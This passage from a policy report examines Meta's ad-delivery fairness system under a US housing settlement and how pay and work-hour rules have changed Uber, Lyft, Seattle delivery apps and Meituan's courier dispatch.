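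The published papers do report some unfavorable results. DiDi includes the cities where its dispatcher did worse, and *MetaStrategy* reports a slight, statistically insignificant fall in the number of transactions. But outsiders can check very little. *DIRECTOR* (2026), which tested a new re-ranker on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, omits the full design of the existing system for confidentiality, so readers can't judge how strong the comparison was.

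Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, released their data and analysis code, including a file on engagement. They also preregistered their design, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. Their method works because a feed passes through the user's browser, where an extension can reorder it. Ride dispatch happens on the company's servers, so a comparable test of a dispatch rule would need the company's cooperation. Scientific American describes such cooperation as increasingly rare in social media research.

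## Meta's ad delivery system under a fairness settlement

Meta's ad delivery system is an unusually well documented case of a production optimizer under a legally imposed fairness constraint. Meta's engineers have described how the constraint works, a reviewer has checked Meta's compliance figures, and academics have tested the system with their own ads, which outsiders can do without Meta's help because anyone can buy an ad on Facebook.

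An advertiser picks an audience, perhaps every adult in one county, and Meta's system decides which of those people see the ad. Whenever a user is about to reach an ad slot, the system runs an auction among the competing ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give each ad's value in the auction as

advertiser bid × estimated action rate + quality score

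The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If the model predicts that women will click on an ad more often than men, women will see it more often, even if the advertiser targeted both. This matters little for shoe ads, but for apartment ads it can mean that people don't hear about a vacancy because of their sex or race.

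### The settlement

In August 2018, a US housing official filed a complaint about Facebook's targeting and delivery of housing ads, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. The next year, Meta settled a separate case with the National Fair Housing Alliance and limited the targeting options for housing advertisers. But a 2022 audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues still found demographic bias in Meta's tools for building audiences, according to Imana and colleagues.

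The government sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, and the court approved a settlement the same month. According to the Justice Department's online summary of the case (2025), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law then allowed. For housing ads, it stopped using Special Ad Audience, a tool that found people similar to a group the advertiser already had. It also agreed to build a system that would reduce disparities in delivery. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

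The penalty was very small for a company of Meta's size, but the Justice Department announced that if it judged the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the case would go to court.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets for "variance", which here means the gap between the audience an ad could have had and the audience it got (not the statistical variance of the earlier sections). By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance by sex to at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions (an impression is one display of an ad to one user), and variance by estimated race to at most 10% for 81.0% of those ads. The agreement also extended court oversight to 27 June 2026.

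### Measuring the gap

Meta calls its solution the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Its engineers describe it in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

VRS first computes a baseline from an ad's eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's baseline, called the eligible ratio, is its share of all the ad impressions this audience received. People who spend more time on Facebook therefore count for more. If an audience is half women but women see 60% of the ads, the baseline for women is 60%.

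The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios:

½ · Σ_g | eligible ratio of g − delivery ratio of g |

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and an ad's delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. The variance is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men for delivery to match the eligible ratios.

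Users report their own sex, but Meta doesn't ask for their race. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code, using census statistics, and assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. The groups are Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

To protect privacy, VRS counts impressions in batches of a fixed size and adds random noise to each batch's totals. The noise partly averages out as batches accumulate, so quadrupling the number of batches halves the relative error in an ad's counts. VRS therefore acts on figures that are late and, early in an ad's run, quite inaccurate. Imana and colleagues note that Meta has disclosed neither the batch size nor the amount of noise.

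### A new controller inside the old auction

VRS changes bids at the decision step and leaves the ranking models unchanged, so Timmaraju and colleagues classify it as post-processing. However, it relies on newly trained models that run alongside the old ones.

One new model turns each user's activity into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the user. Meta trains it on clicks, without fields for race or sex, and recomputes the embeddings daily. Two controllers, one for sex and one for race, then use the embedding and the direction of the ad's current gaps to determine whether to raise the ad's bid for that user.

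The engineers trained the controllers in a simulator that replayed logged auctions. Each controller had to learn which users belonged to an under-served group without data on any individual's sex or race. Its only feedback was a noisy total for each batch of impressions. If women were under-served and a batch of ten impressions went to seven women and three men, the total before noise was 7 − 3 = 4. The controller's network assigned a number to each user in the batch, and training adjusted the network until these numbers added up to roughly the batch's total.

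Over many batches, the number for a given kind of user should approach p − (1 − p), where p is the chance that such a user belongs to the under-served sex. The controller raises the bid when this number is positive, which happens when p is above one half. So VRS works only as well as a user's activity predicts the user's sex or race. The controller doesn't receive those fields directly, but it has to rely on activity that correlates with them.

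Meta presents the method as reinforcement learning, but the problem is much easier than ride dispatch. Raising a bid for one user doesn't affect which user appears next, so the controller can take the best immediate action each time. Unlike a ride-dispatch system, it has no value function for future trips that a new rule could make wrong.

VRS then raises the bid only if both controllers signal an increase. If their signals differ, it leaves the bid unchanged. To raise a bid, VRS multiplies the advertiser's part of the total by a fixed factor. Suppose that part is 2 for an apartment ad and the quality score is 1, for a total of 3, while the leading rival has a total of 4. A factor of 1.6 raises the apartment ad's total to 4.2, and it wins. Meta calls the factor a multiplier, but unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it is the same size whether the ad is 1 or 20 percentage points from its baseline.

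In a second version, VRS lowers the bid whenever it would otherwise have left it alone. In past auctions, the factor that raises bids would have taken a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time, while the factor that lowers them would have taken it to the bottom about 85% of the time. If Meta applies the change after the vote, as its description suggests, a tie also lowers the bid. If each controller independently voted to raise the bid for half of all users, VRS would then raise it for a quarter of users and lower it for the rest. That seems likely to reduce an ad's total delivery unless something else compensates, but the engineers report no figures on this.

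Meta worked with the Justice Department for more than a year before launching VRS for housing ads in January 2023, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

### Meta's simulations and live tests

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in the simulator and then in a two-week A/B test on Meta's live system. Among housing ads with at least 300 impressions, they measured the share whose variance exceeded 10% and reported how much VRS reduced it.

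| Version | Test | Reduction for sex | Reduction for estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bids only | Simulation | 84% | 51% |
| Raise bids only | Live | 54% | 30% |
| Raise and lower bids | Simulation | 92% | 68% |
| Raise and lower bids | Live | 76% | 54% |

The live results are good but clearly worse than the simulated ones. The engineers attribute the gap to the infrastructure needed to serve live traffic and to a simulator that only approximates real auctions. This is the second system in this report, after DiDi's dispatcher, whose gains were smaller in live use than in the company's own simulator.

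Race is harder than sex in every row, possibly because a user's activity reveals sex more clearly than race. The race figures also contain errors from guessing race by surname.

These are relative reductions, and Meta doesn't publish the starting share of ads over the limit. If 40 of every 100 ads had been over the limit for race, a 54% reduction would leave about 18, just under the roughly 20 that the settlement's final target allows for ads of that size.

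The paper also gives no figures for revenue, clicks, ad prices or the number of people reached. The tests therefore show that VRS changed the fairness measure, but not how it affected these other outcomes.

### The compliance reports

The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm, and the Justice Department consented. The table shows the targets and results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024. Each figure is the percentage of housing ads within the variance limit.

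| Ads | Limit | Target for April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| | Sex, 5% | 73.2 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| | Race, 10% | 72.2 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3 | 61.0 | 68.8 |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| | Sex, 5% | 68.5 | 78.3 | 86.3 |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7 | 80.1 | 83.8 |
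| | Race, 5% | 48.5 | 56.8 | 64.0 |

Meta met all eight targets with some room to spare. Guidehouse recalculated the results from Meta's data and got exactly the same percentages.

Both sets of calculations began with the same totals for each ad, so the exact match confirms only the steps after that point. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so to check the earlier steps it created a synthetic dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, ran it through Meta's sampling and race-estimation procedures, and compared the output with its own. The procedures worked much as intended.

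Guidehouse also looked for errors that could have put Meta above the target. Some impressions were left out of the calculations, for instance because Meta couldn't estimate a user's ZIP code, and some audience samples were too small. When Guidehouse counted every seriously affected ad as a failure, the 10% race result for ads with at least 300 impressions fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. In an earlier report, Guidehouse noted that its figures excluded some ads whose advertisers had selected more than one special category.

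The reviews are decent evidence that Meta calculated its figures correctly. The Justice Department said Meta had to supply any information needed to verify the targets, with the court settling disputes. But according to Imana and colleagues, Meta paid the reviewer, who ran no test ads and received no information about costs. None of the targets concerned costs, so Meta could pass every review however expensive its ads became.

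### What an ad can do and still pass

Variance is calculated from impressions, and one person can see the same ad many times. Imana and colleagues describe an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Each sex gets half the impressions, so with an even baseline the variance is zero. A landlord running that ad would still hear from far more men. They recommend counting each person once, a measure advertisers call reach.

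The 10% limit is also lenient for small groups, because it is 10% of all the ad's impressions. If Hispanic users make up 10% of the baseline and the ad reaches none of them, the variance is exactly 10% and the ad passes, provided the missing impressions go to the other groups. The 5% limit is stricter but applies to far fewer ads, since Meta may exceed it for race on 39% of the larger ones.

The targets give every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta can therefore miss the 10% race limit on 19% of the larger ads and choose which ones. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for 1.03 billion, or 78.9%, while a random 19% would have accounted for about 250 million. The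 5% limit exempts 39% of ads, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of impressions.

Nothing suggests that Meta has used this loophole. The Justice Department said that VRS would run on all housing ads, so it covers large ones too, though its results for them could be poor. Meta's compliance was also slightly better for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider set, and it would probably have been worse if Meta had neglected everything above that mark. This is weak evidence about ads with a million impressions, however. The estimate of the loophole's size also assumes that housing ads are about as unequal in size as political ones. A simple remedy would be to set separate targets for small and large ads and have the reviewer check both.

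The settlement's most serious gap is that it allows levelling down. Suppose an apartment ad with an even baseline would normally get 700 impressions among women and 300 among men, a variance of 20%. Meta could bring the variance to zero by cutting women's impressions to 300, without making any man better off. This would count as a complete success under the settlement's terms because they set no minimum for total impressions.

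### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Meta applies VRS to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing. Imana and colleagues measured its effect by running the same ad twice, once with the housing label and once without it.

They used six ads that were not for housing, because Meta requires the label on housing ads and may reject those without it. They expected an ad for a hair product to skew towards Black women and one for golf to skew towards White men. Two others were for universities, and two were for insurance and financial products. They took the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience list had 30,000 people, divided equally between Black and White men and women. Each copy of an ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20, and the average copy received about 1,500 impressions.

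Meta reports the sex and location of the people who see an ad but not their race. For the race tests, the auditors drew Black voters from some media markets and White voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from location. They tested each of six ads three times for each of two characteristics. This gave 36 pairs, which would cost about $1,440 in total if Meta spent the full budget for every copy.

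Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 of them. The results for sex are less informative, because 15 of those 18 ads were already below 5% without VRS.

The auditors had to estimate the baseline because only Meta knows how many ads each user has seen. They used the average audience of the VRS ads themselves, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is somewhat circular, because if VRS had pushed every ad towards the same wrong mix, its variance would still have looked small. However, the estimate is very close to the makeup of the subset of voters Meta could match to accounts, which was about 43% Black and 45% male. The finding that VRS brings ads close to their eligible audience is therefore fairly secure, at least for Black and White users.

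### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, VRS reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. At that rate, a $20 campaign that would reach 1,000 people without VRS would reach about 900 with it.

That is a much larger loss than LinkedIn found when it re-ranked job candidates, where messages changed by less than 1%. One likely reason is that LinkedIn can move a candidate up a list without spending money, while an ad has to compete with other ads for each slot, and some users are more expensive to reach than others. When VRS moves a campaign towards more expensive users, the same budget buys less. Repeated impressions to the same person could also reduce reach, and the settlement's measure doesn't discourage them.

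Advertisers and the people who would have seen their ads bear the loss. If a campaign spends its full budget either way, Meta earns the same from it. VRS changes bids on the advertiser's behalf without the advertiser's knowledge, so a landlord would see only that the campaign had reached fewer people than expected.

Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the six pairs that used the hair product ad to see which users lost out. In four of them, both groups saw less of the ad under VRS. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it and the other had no comparable gain. These counts come from a corrected version of the paper, after the auditors found an error in the original figures for men.

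Levelling down did happen, but in a test of one ad, for a product that most of the people who lost out could easily find elsewhere. VRS cut Black users' share of the ad's impressions from between 60% and 65% to about 43%, which shows that it moves a group's share towards the baseline from above as well as from below. A housing ad that was especially popular with Black users would presumably lose some of that audience in the same way.

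The exact percentages are uncertain. The auditors chose several of the ads because they expected skewed delivery, so VRS might have less to correct in a typical apartment ad. VRS took a few hours to start working, a large part of a 24-hour campaign, and its costs could be higher or lower in a month-long campaign with a budget of thousands of dollars. The two copies of an ad went to different random audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. The housing label may also change parts of Meta's system other than VRS, in which case the comparison includes those effects too.

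None of these problems would obviously make reach appear to fall when it hadn't. Reach fell in most of the pairs, across several kinds of ad. A loss of about a tenth is a reasonable estimate for small campaigns like these, but there is no public figure for large ones.

### Where Meta had no legal target

The settlement's targets cover only housing ads, but Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads. VRS now applies to any ad that the advertiser identifies as a housing, employment, or credit ad, according to *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the civil rights group Upturn.

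Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again with the other two labels, on three audiences each.

| Label | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With the estimated baseline of 42%, the employment and credit versions had a variance of at least 13%, above the 10% limit for housing ads. VRS seems to have had some effect in these categories, but much less than in housing.

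The difference comes from a single ad, and Meta may have had a technical reason for it, but the most natural explanation is that Meta set VRS to correct less where no court was checking. The same code can enforce a constraint strictly or loosely, so Meta's use of VRS for job ads is weak evidence that it delivers them fairly. The auditors ask Meta to publish its targets for these categories.

### Splitting the budget

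Some loss of reach might be unavoidable if fairness means buying more expensive impressions. Imana and colleagues tested this with a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. They repeated the comparison 36 times with the same six ads.

The split campaigns reached more Black users, White users, women and men in the vast majority of comparisons, and each person cost less to reach. The auditors chart these results but don't give an average gain. Still, if splitting a campaign reaches more people in every group for the same money, VRS can't be on the Pareto front for reach.

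Splitting probably works well because the old optimizer can still find the interested people who are cheapest to reach within each group. VRS estimates a user's group from past activity and then raises or lowers the bid by a fixed factor, which is a crude way to spend a small budget.

Spending equally on men and women doesn't guarantee equal delivery. If it costs $10 to reach 1,000 men and $12.50 to reach 1,000 women, spending $5 on each group reaches 500 men and 400 women. With one impression per person and a baseline of half men and half women, the variance is 5.6%, which is within the 10% limit but above the 5% one.

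The comparison also slightly favored the auditors, who knew each person's race and sex from voter records. Meta has to infer race and keeps both out of its controllers. If Meta ran the method itself, it would put some people in the wrong group and might lose part of the advantage. Housing advertisers can't use the method because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on protected characteristics. Meta would also need eight budgets per ad, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial categories, and the smallest might be too small to spend well.

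The published results compare budget splitting with VRS, not with an ordinary campaign, so they show that Meta could have lost less reach but not that fairness is possible without losing any. Imana and colleagues offer budget splitting as proof that better designs exist and do not specify a final design.

They suggest other changes that would keep VRS. Meta could add a requirement that total impressions not fall, which would rule out the crudest levelling down. It could also use the raised bid to decide who wins the auction but not to set the price, so that Meta would bear part of the cost. A different approach would let users turn off personalized selection for housing, job and credit ads. Ebadolahi, who gave feedback on the audit, similarly recommends asking people which of these ads they want and relying less on the platform's judgement of what is relevant to them.

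### After June 2026

Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Its main public statement about VRS came out in 2023, two years before the audit, and does not cover the cost to advertisers.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and there seems to be no public record of what happened then. In December 2025 the Justice Department listed only five reviewer reports, the last from October 2024, although the settlement called for a compliance report every four months. The department's separate page for compliance news, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, had not changed for a year as of January 2026.

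In May 2026, a month before the deadline, Meta still required advertisers to label their housing, employment and financial ads, according to its developer page *Special Ad Categories*, updated that month. VRS depends on those labels, but Meta could keep them and weaken VRS or turn it off. The Fair Housing Act applies either way. Unless the parties agreed to an extension, though, Meta no longer has a numerical target for housing ads, just as it has none for the employment and credit ads that VRS barely corrected in the audit. An outsider could run the paired ads again to find out whether that has made a difference.

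## Pay floors and work rules imposed on running platforms

The settlement made Meta change its auction. Laws on pay and working hours rarely require specific changes to a platform's software, so the company decides how to adjust fares, hiring, deadlines and access to the app. Drivers also change their behavior in response, which the simulated fleets could not do.

Much of the evidence on pay comes down to two numbers. A driver's hourly income is

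pay per busy hour × share of logged-in time spent busy

A law can raise the first number, but drivers gain little if the second falls.

### Uber's pay algorithm in Britain

Until 2023, Uber based British fares on time and distance and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, starting in London. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip, so its share varies. No law set a minimum for driver pay on each trip. The UK Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that working time includes all the time a driver is logged in and available, but Uber still paid drivers only for the time they spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger.

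*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measures how Uber drivers' pay changed, using records from 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used data protection law to get their records from Uber, and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange collected them.

| Average hourly pay after inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
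|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Per hour driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. If they had stayed as busy as before, pay per logged-in hour would have fallen only to about £21.50, so roughly four fifths of the fall came from longer waits.

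That makes the fall harder to attribute to the algorithm. Binns and colleagues can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of other changes in the same period, such as changes in the number of drivers. Several drivers in the study complained that many new drivers had joined, which would also have lengthened waits.

To study inequality, Binns and colleagues followed the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Their earnings then diverged, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Average hourly earnings for all 114 fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than in the whole sample, so the two hourly figures probably aren't adjusted for inflation.

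Uber told the BBC, in *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, that it did not recognize the figures and that its average share had been stable for several years. The study partly supports the second claim, since Uber's mean share of the fare was still 25%, although the median had risen to 29%. Uber took a larger share of expensive trips and sometimes lost money on others, so the average could stay stable even if the share changed a lot for many drivers.

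Dynamic pricing replaced the fixed formula for drivers' pay with an amount the system can set for each trip. Passengers paid more, and most drivers in the sample earned less. But the sample is a tiny part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and those who sign up to request their records may be unhappier than most.

### New York's formula

New York City's minimum pay rule for Uber and Lyft drivers, in force since February 2019, covers waiting time by raising the pay for each trip. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives the formula, which until that year was

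minimum pay = (rate per mile × miles + rate per minute × minutes) ÷ U

U, the utilization rate, is the total time drivers spend with passengers divided by the total time they are logged in, across both companies. In the commission's example, drivers log in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, so U is 50%. A trip worth $20 at the basic rates must then pay $40.

If utilization over a calendar year was at least 53%, the commission let the companies use 58% in the formula for the next year. If it was lower, they had to use the actual figure from the following March. *High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules* (Glynn, 2025), a presentation by the commission's research director, explains that this leeway was meant to prevent lockouts, in which a company stops drivers from logging in.

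It also created a cliff. The table below applies the formula to a 30-minute, 7.5-mile trip, using the rates in the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.49%* (2024) without adjusting for later inflation.

| Utilization last year | Rate used in the formula | Minimum pay for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 58% | $27.69 |
| 53% | 58% | $27.69 |
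| 52% | 52% | $30.89 |
| 50% | 50% | $32.12 |

A fall of one percentage point, from 53% to 52%, would raise the minimum by more than 11% for a year.

### Why the companies locked drivers out

A company can raise utilization by finding more passengers, taking on fewer drivers or giving each driver less time between trips. It can also stop idle drivers from logging in. Suppose drivers are logged in for 100,000 hours and carry passengers for 52,000 of them. If the company blocks access for 2,000 of the idle hours, utilization rises from 52% to 53.1% with no extra trips, although the drivers may still be sitting in their cars during the hours that are no longer counted.

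In the 12 months to April 2024, utilization was 53.3%, barely above the threshold. Uber began locking drivers out in May, and some drivers said their pay had fallen by as much as half, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024). Lyft also used lockouts that summer.

Bloomberg's reporters collected more than 7,300 screenshots from nearly 900 drivers over three weeks. One of the reporters describes the project in GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts*. Lockouts happened at almost every hour of the day. More than 430 took place near areas where high demand had pushed up fares, and fares then rose further in nearly half of those cases. Uber also locked out 81 drivers during periods when it had guaranteed them access.

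The screenshots cast doubt on Uber's explanation that it restricted access when demand was low, but they can't show what share of working time the city's drivers lost, because the drivers chose to take part. Uber agreed that lockouts were "horrible" but said the only alternative under the rule was to remove drivers from the app altogether. The commission blames the companies for continuing to add drivers when there weren't enough trips for them.

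The rule didn't change the dispatcher's objective, but lockouts changed its inputs by removing people from the list of available drivers. This first hurt the drivers who lost hours, but a higher utilization rate also held down the following year's minimum pay for all drivers.

The companies avoided the higher minimum. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* lists $1.414 a mile and $0.605 a minute from March 2025, roughly the 2024 rates plus inflation. The minimum was therefore still based on 58% utilization, so actual utilization in 2024 must have reached at least 53%. It is unclear how much the lockouts contributed, because both companies had also agreed to pause hiring, according to TipRanks' *New York City reaches agreements with Uber and Lyft to reduce lockouts*. Uber stopped its lockouts in early September 2024, and Lyft stopped later.

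### Fixing the rate

In June 2025 the commission adopted a rule that ended the annual recalculation. The rule set utilization for the per-minute part of the formula at 53.3%, the level before the lockouts. For the per-mile part it set a separate rate of 68.5%, the share of miles that drivers cover with a passenger. The two rates differ because drivers don't necessarily drive the whole time they wait for a passenger.

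The rule also requires 72 hours' notice before a company denies a driver access on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must normally keep access open for 16 hours, and each violation carries a $500 fine. A company can still limit the number of drivers, as long as it gives notice.

When the new rates took effect in August 2025, the minimum for the commission's sample trip rose about 1%, from about $28.76 to $29.07. The commission described this as a 5% increase because it compared the new rates with the 2024 minimum of $27.69, which had already been raised for inflation by March 2025.

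The rate per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241, while the rate per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659, so the minimum fell for any trip that averaged more than about 19 miles an hour. The minimum for a 15-mile, half-hour trip fell from $39.36 to $38.39. Drivers complained about the lower minimum for faster trips in comments on the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025).

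Fixing the rate removes most of a platform's reason to lock drivers out, but it also weakens its reason to keep them busy. At the August rates, a driver who earns the minimum on trips like the sample one makes about $58 per hour with a passenger, or $31 per logged-in hour at 53.3% utilization. If utilization dropped to 45%, pay per logged-in hour would fall to about $26 until the commission passed a new rule.

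Utilization seems to have held up so far. It averaged 54.8% in the first eight months of 2025, according to the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (2025). In December, however, Uber began admitting drivers from a waiting list of about 10,000, the newsletter reported in *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (2025).

The commission's pay figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (Hines, 2026) reports that full-time Uber and Lyft drivers earned a median of about $61 an hour before expenses, up from $46 in 2019. The testimony doesn't define an hour or adjust for inflation. Since $61 is so close to the minimum pay per hour with a passenger, it probably leaves out waiting time, much like Uber's preferred measure in Britain.

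Weekly earnings changed less. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) reports median weekly earnings of roughly $1,100 to $1,400 before expenses, with only a small increase after the new rule.

Lyft had warned that higher minimums would force it to raise fares and would reduce demand. The license review shows that trips rose 4.9% in the year to December 2025, while the average wait for a ride rose from 4.8 to 5.4 minutes between January 2025 and January 2026. Neither change can be attributed to the pay rule, because a new congestion toll took effect in Manhattan during this period, Uber was passing more than 800,000 Manhattan requests a month to taxis, and there is no comparison group of New York drivers working without the rule.

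### Seattle's minimum for each delivery

New York tightly limits new licenses for ride-hailing vehicles, so higher pay can't attract an unlimited number of cars. Seattle's delivery market is much easier to enter. Since January 2024, the city has required apps to pay couriers a minimum amount for each task they complete.

*Delivering Higher Pay* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) estimated the effects using records that follow individual drivers across apps. It compared people who had delivered in Seattle before the law with people who had worked elsewhere in Washington State. The sample covered about 2.8 million tasks by nearly 6,000 workers, according to Hoodline's *Seattle's Big Delivery Pay Hike Vanishes Before Drivers See It* (2026).

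| Outcome for drivers already in Seattle | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Base pay per task | From about $5 to more than $12 |
| Tips | Fell enough to offset more than a third of the rise in base pay |
| Wait for a task | About 5 minutes longer |
| Tasks per month | 20–30% fewer among active drivers |
| Total time spent working | No evidence of a reduction |
| Monthly earnings | No lasting change |

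The figures for changes in tips, waits and tasks are less certain than the rest because they come from AllMind AI's *Seattle passed a law to pay gig workers more and it backfired*, a machine-written summary of an article by the three economists. They are consistent with each other, since if total pay per task rises by a third and a driver completes a quarter fewer tasks, monthly earnings stay the same.

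An and colleagues explain the result by free entry. Suppose a courier completes three tasks an hour at $10 each, earning $30. If a law raises pay to $15 per task, hourly earnings rise to $45 and more people start delivering, until each courier gets only two tasks an hour and earns $30 again. A fall in orders makes earnings return to that level faster.

DoorDash reported 30,000 fewer orders in the first few weeks, and Uber Eats reported a 30% drop, according to an article critical of the law in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). These early company figures have no comparison group.

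Customers paid for part of the increase through new fees of about $5 per order. Drivers who were already working got no lasting rise in monthly earnings, and they drove further between tasks, so their income after fuel may have fallen. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, concluded that the policy had backfired. That is fair for these drivers, but the estimate does not cover people who took up delivery work because of the law. If those new drivers had no better job, some of the money reached people who needed it.

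This is the strongest causal evidence in this section, because a statewide change, such as a fall in demand for delivery, would also show up in the comparison group. The study can't separate the effect of the pay minimum from the effects of the apps' responses, such as adding fees and making it harder to tip. The law changed only payments, and there is no sign that the apps had to alter how they match couriers with orders.

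### A different result for couriers in New York

New York City's minimum pay law for delivery workers seems to have done better. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) cites a city report that found the law raised wages, though unsafe conditions and the risk of losing access to the apps remained.

The apps made some of the same changes in New York City as in Seattle. When the city's law took effect in December 2023, DoorDash and Uber raised customers' fees and moved the tipping option to after checkout. The city estimates that changes to the apps cost workers more than $550 million in tips, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026).

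The results in the two cities may differ because of their markets or the details of their laws, and the findings may not measure the same thing. Hourly wages can rise for the workers who remain while others get fewer hours or lose their accounts. New York was assessing its own law, whereas the Seattle economists were independent and had a comparison group. The Seattle finding is therefore stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only one city.

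Before Seattle passed its law, the labor group Working Washington predicted in *New report finds Seattle gig workers average just $9.58/hour in net pay* that raising gig workers' pay to the minimum wage after expenses would add about $79 million to their incomes. That forecast holds only if workers keep roughly the same number of tasks, and the later study suggests they did not.

### Deadlines and fatigue at Meituan

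In China, public pressure has centred on delivery deadlines, which are much more closely tied to the dispatcher's calculations than pay is. According to a paper by Zhang, the average delivery took an hour in 2016 and now takes under 30 minutes. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* reported that the apps often directed couriers to ride against traffic, so they had to either risk their safety or lose income for delivering late. In July 2021, the government issued guidance telling platforms to relax their deadlines and stop basing performance targets on the strictest results an algorithm could produce.

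That September, Meituan, one of the country's largest delivery platforms, publicly explained how it set delivery times (Caixin Global, *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set*, 2021). Two months later, couriers still described the old problems to Seow and Zhang (2021), reporters for the news agency AFP. One said that his deadline included the time a restaurant took to prepare the food, which he couldn't control. These are individual accounts, but they give some reason to doubt that disclosure had fixed the deadlines.

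The larger changes came after a 55-year-old courier collapsed and died in Hangzhou in September 2024. That December, Meituan and its rival Ele.me confirmed they would force couriers offline after excessive shifts, according to Caixin Global's *China's Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders* (2024). Ele.me said it had introduced rest measures nationwide in August, before the death, according to Lu's *Chinese Takeout Sites Meituan, Ele.me Step Up Efforts to Prevent Delivery Rider Fatigue* (2024).

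Meituan's system first prompts couriers to rest. If they keep working past a further limit, they can finish their current delivery but get no new orders until the next day. Like the run-time filters described earlier, this removes some couriers from the pool without changing how the dispatcher ranks the others.

Couriers may lose income under this protection. According to TechNode's *Meituan pilots policy to log off overworked delivery riders automatically* (2024), platforms typically raise pay once a courier has completed a certain number of orders, so a courier who has to stop early could miss the best-paid part of the day. Couriers could also keep working by switching to another app, unless the platforms share records of working hours.

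Late penalties took longer to remove. At the end of December 2024, Meituan said it had replaced fines with points for all Meituan Express couriers in 80 cities and would do the same for other types of courier by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). A separate program for crowdsourced couriers, who choose their own hours, began in Quanzhou and had reached 22 cities by August 2025, according to TMTPost's *Meituan to Fully Eliminate Overtime Penalties for Delivery Riders* (2025).

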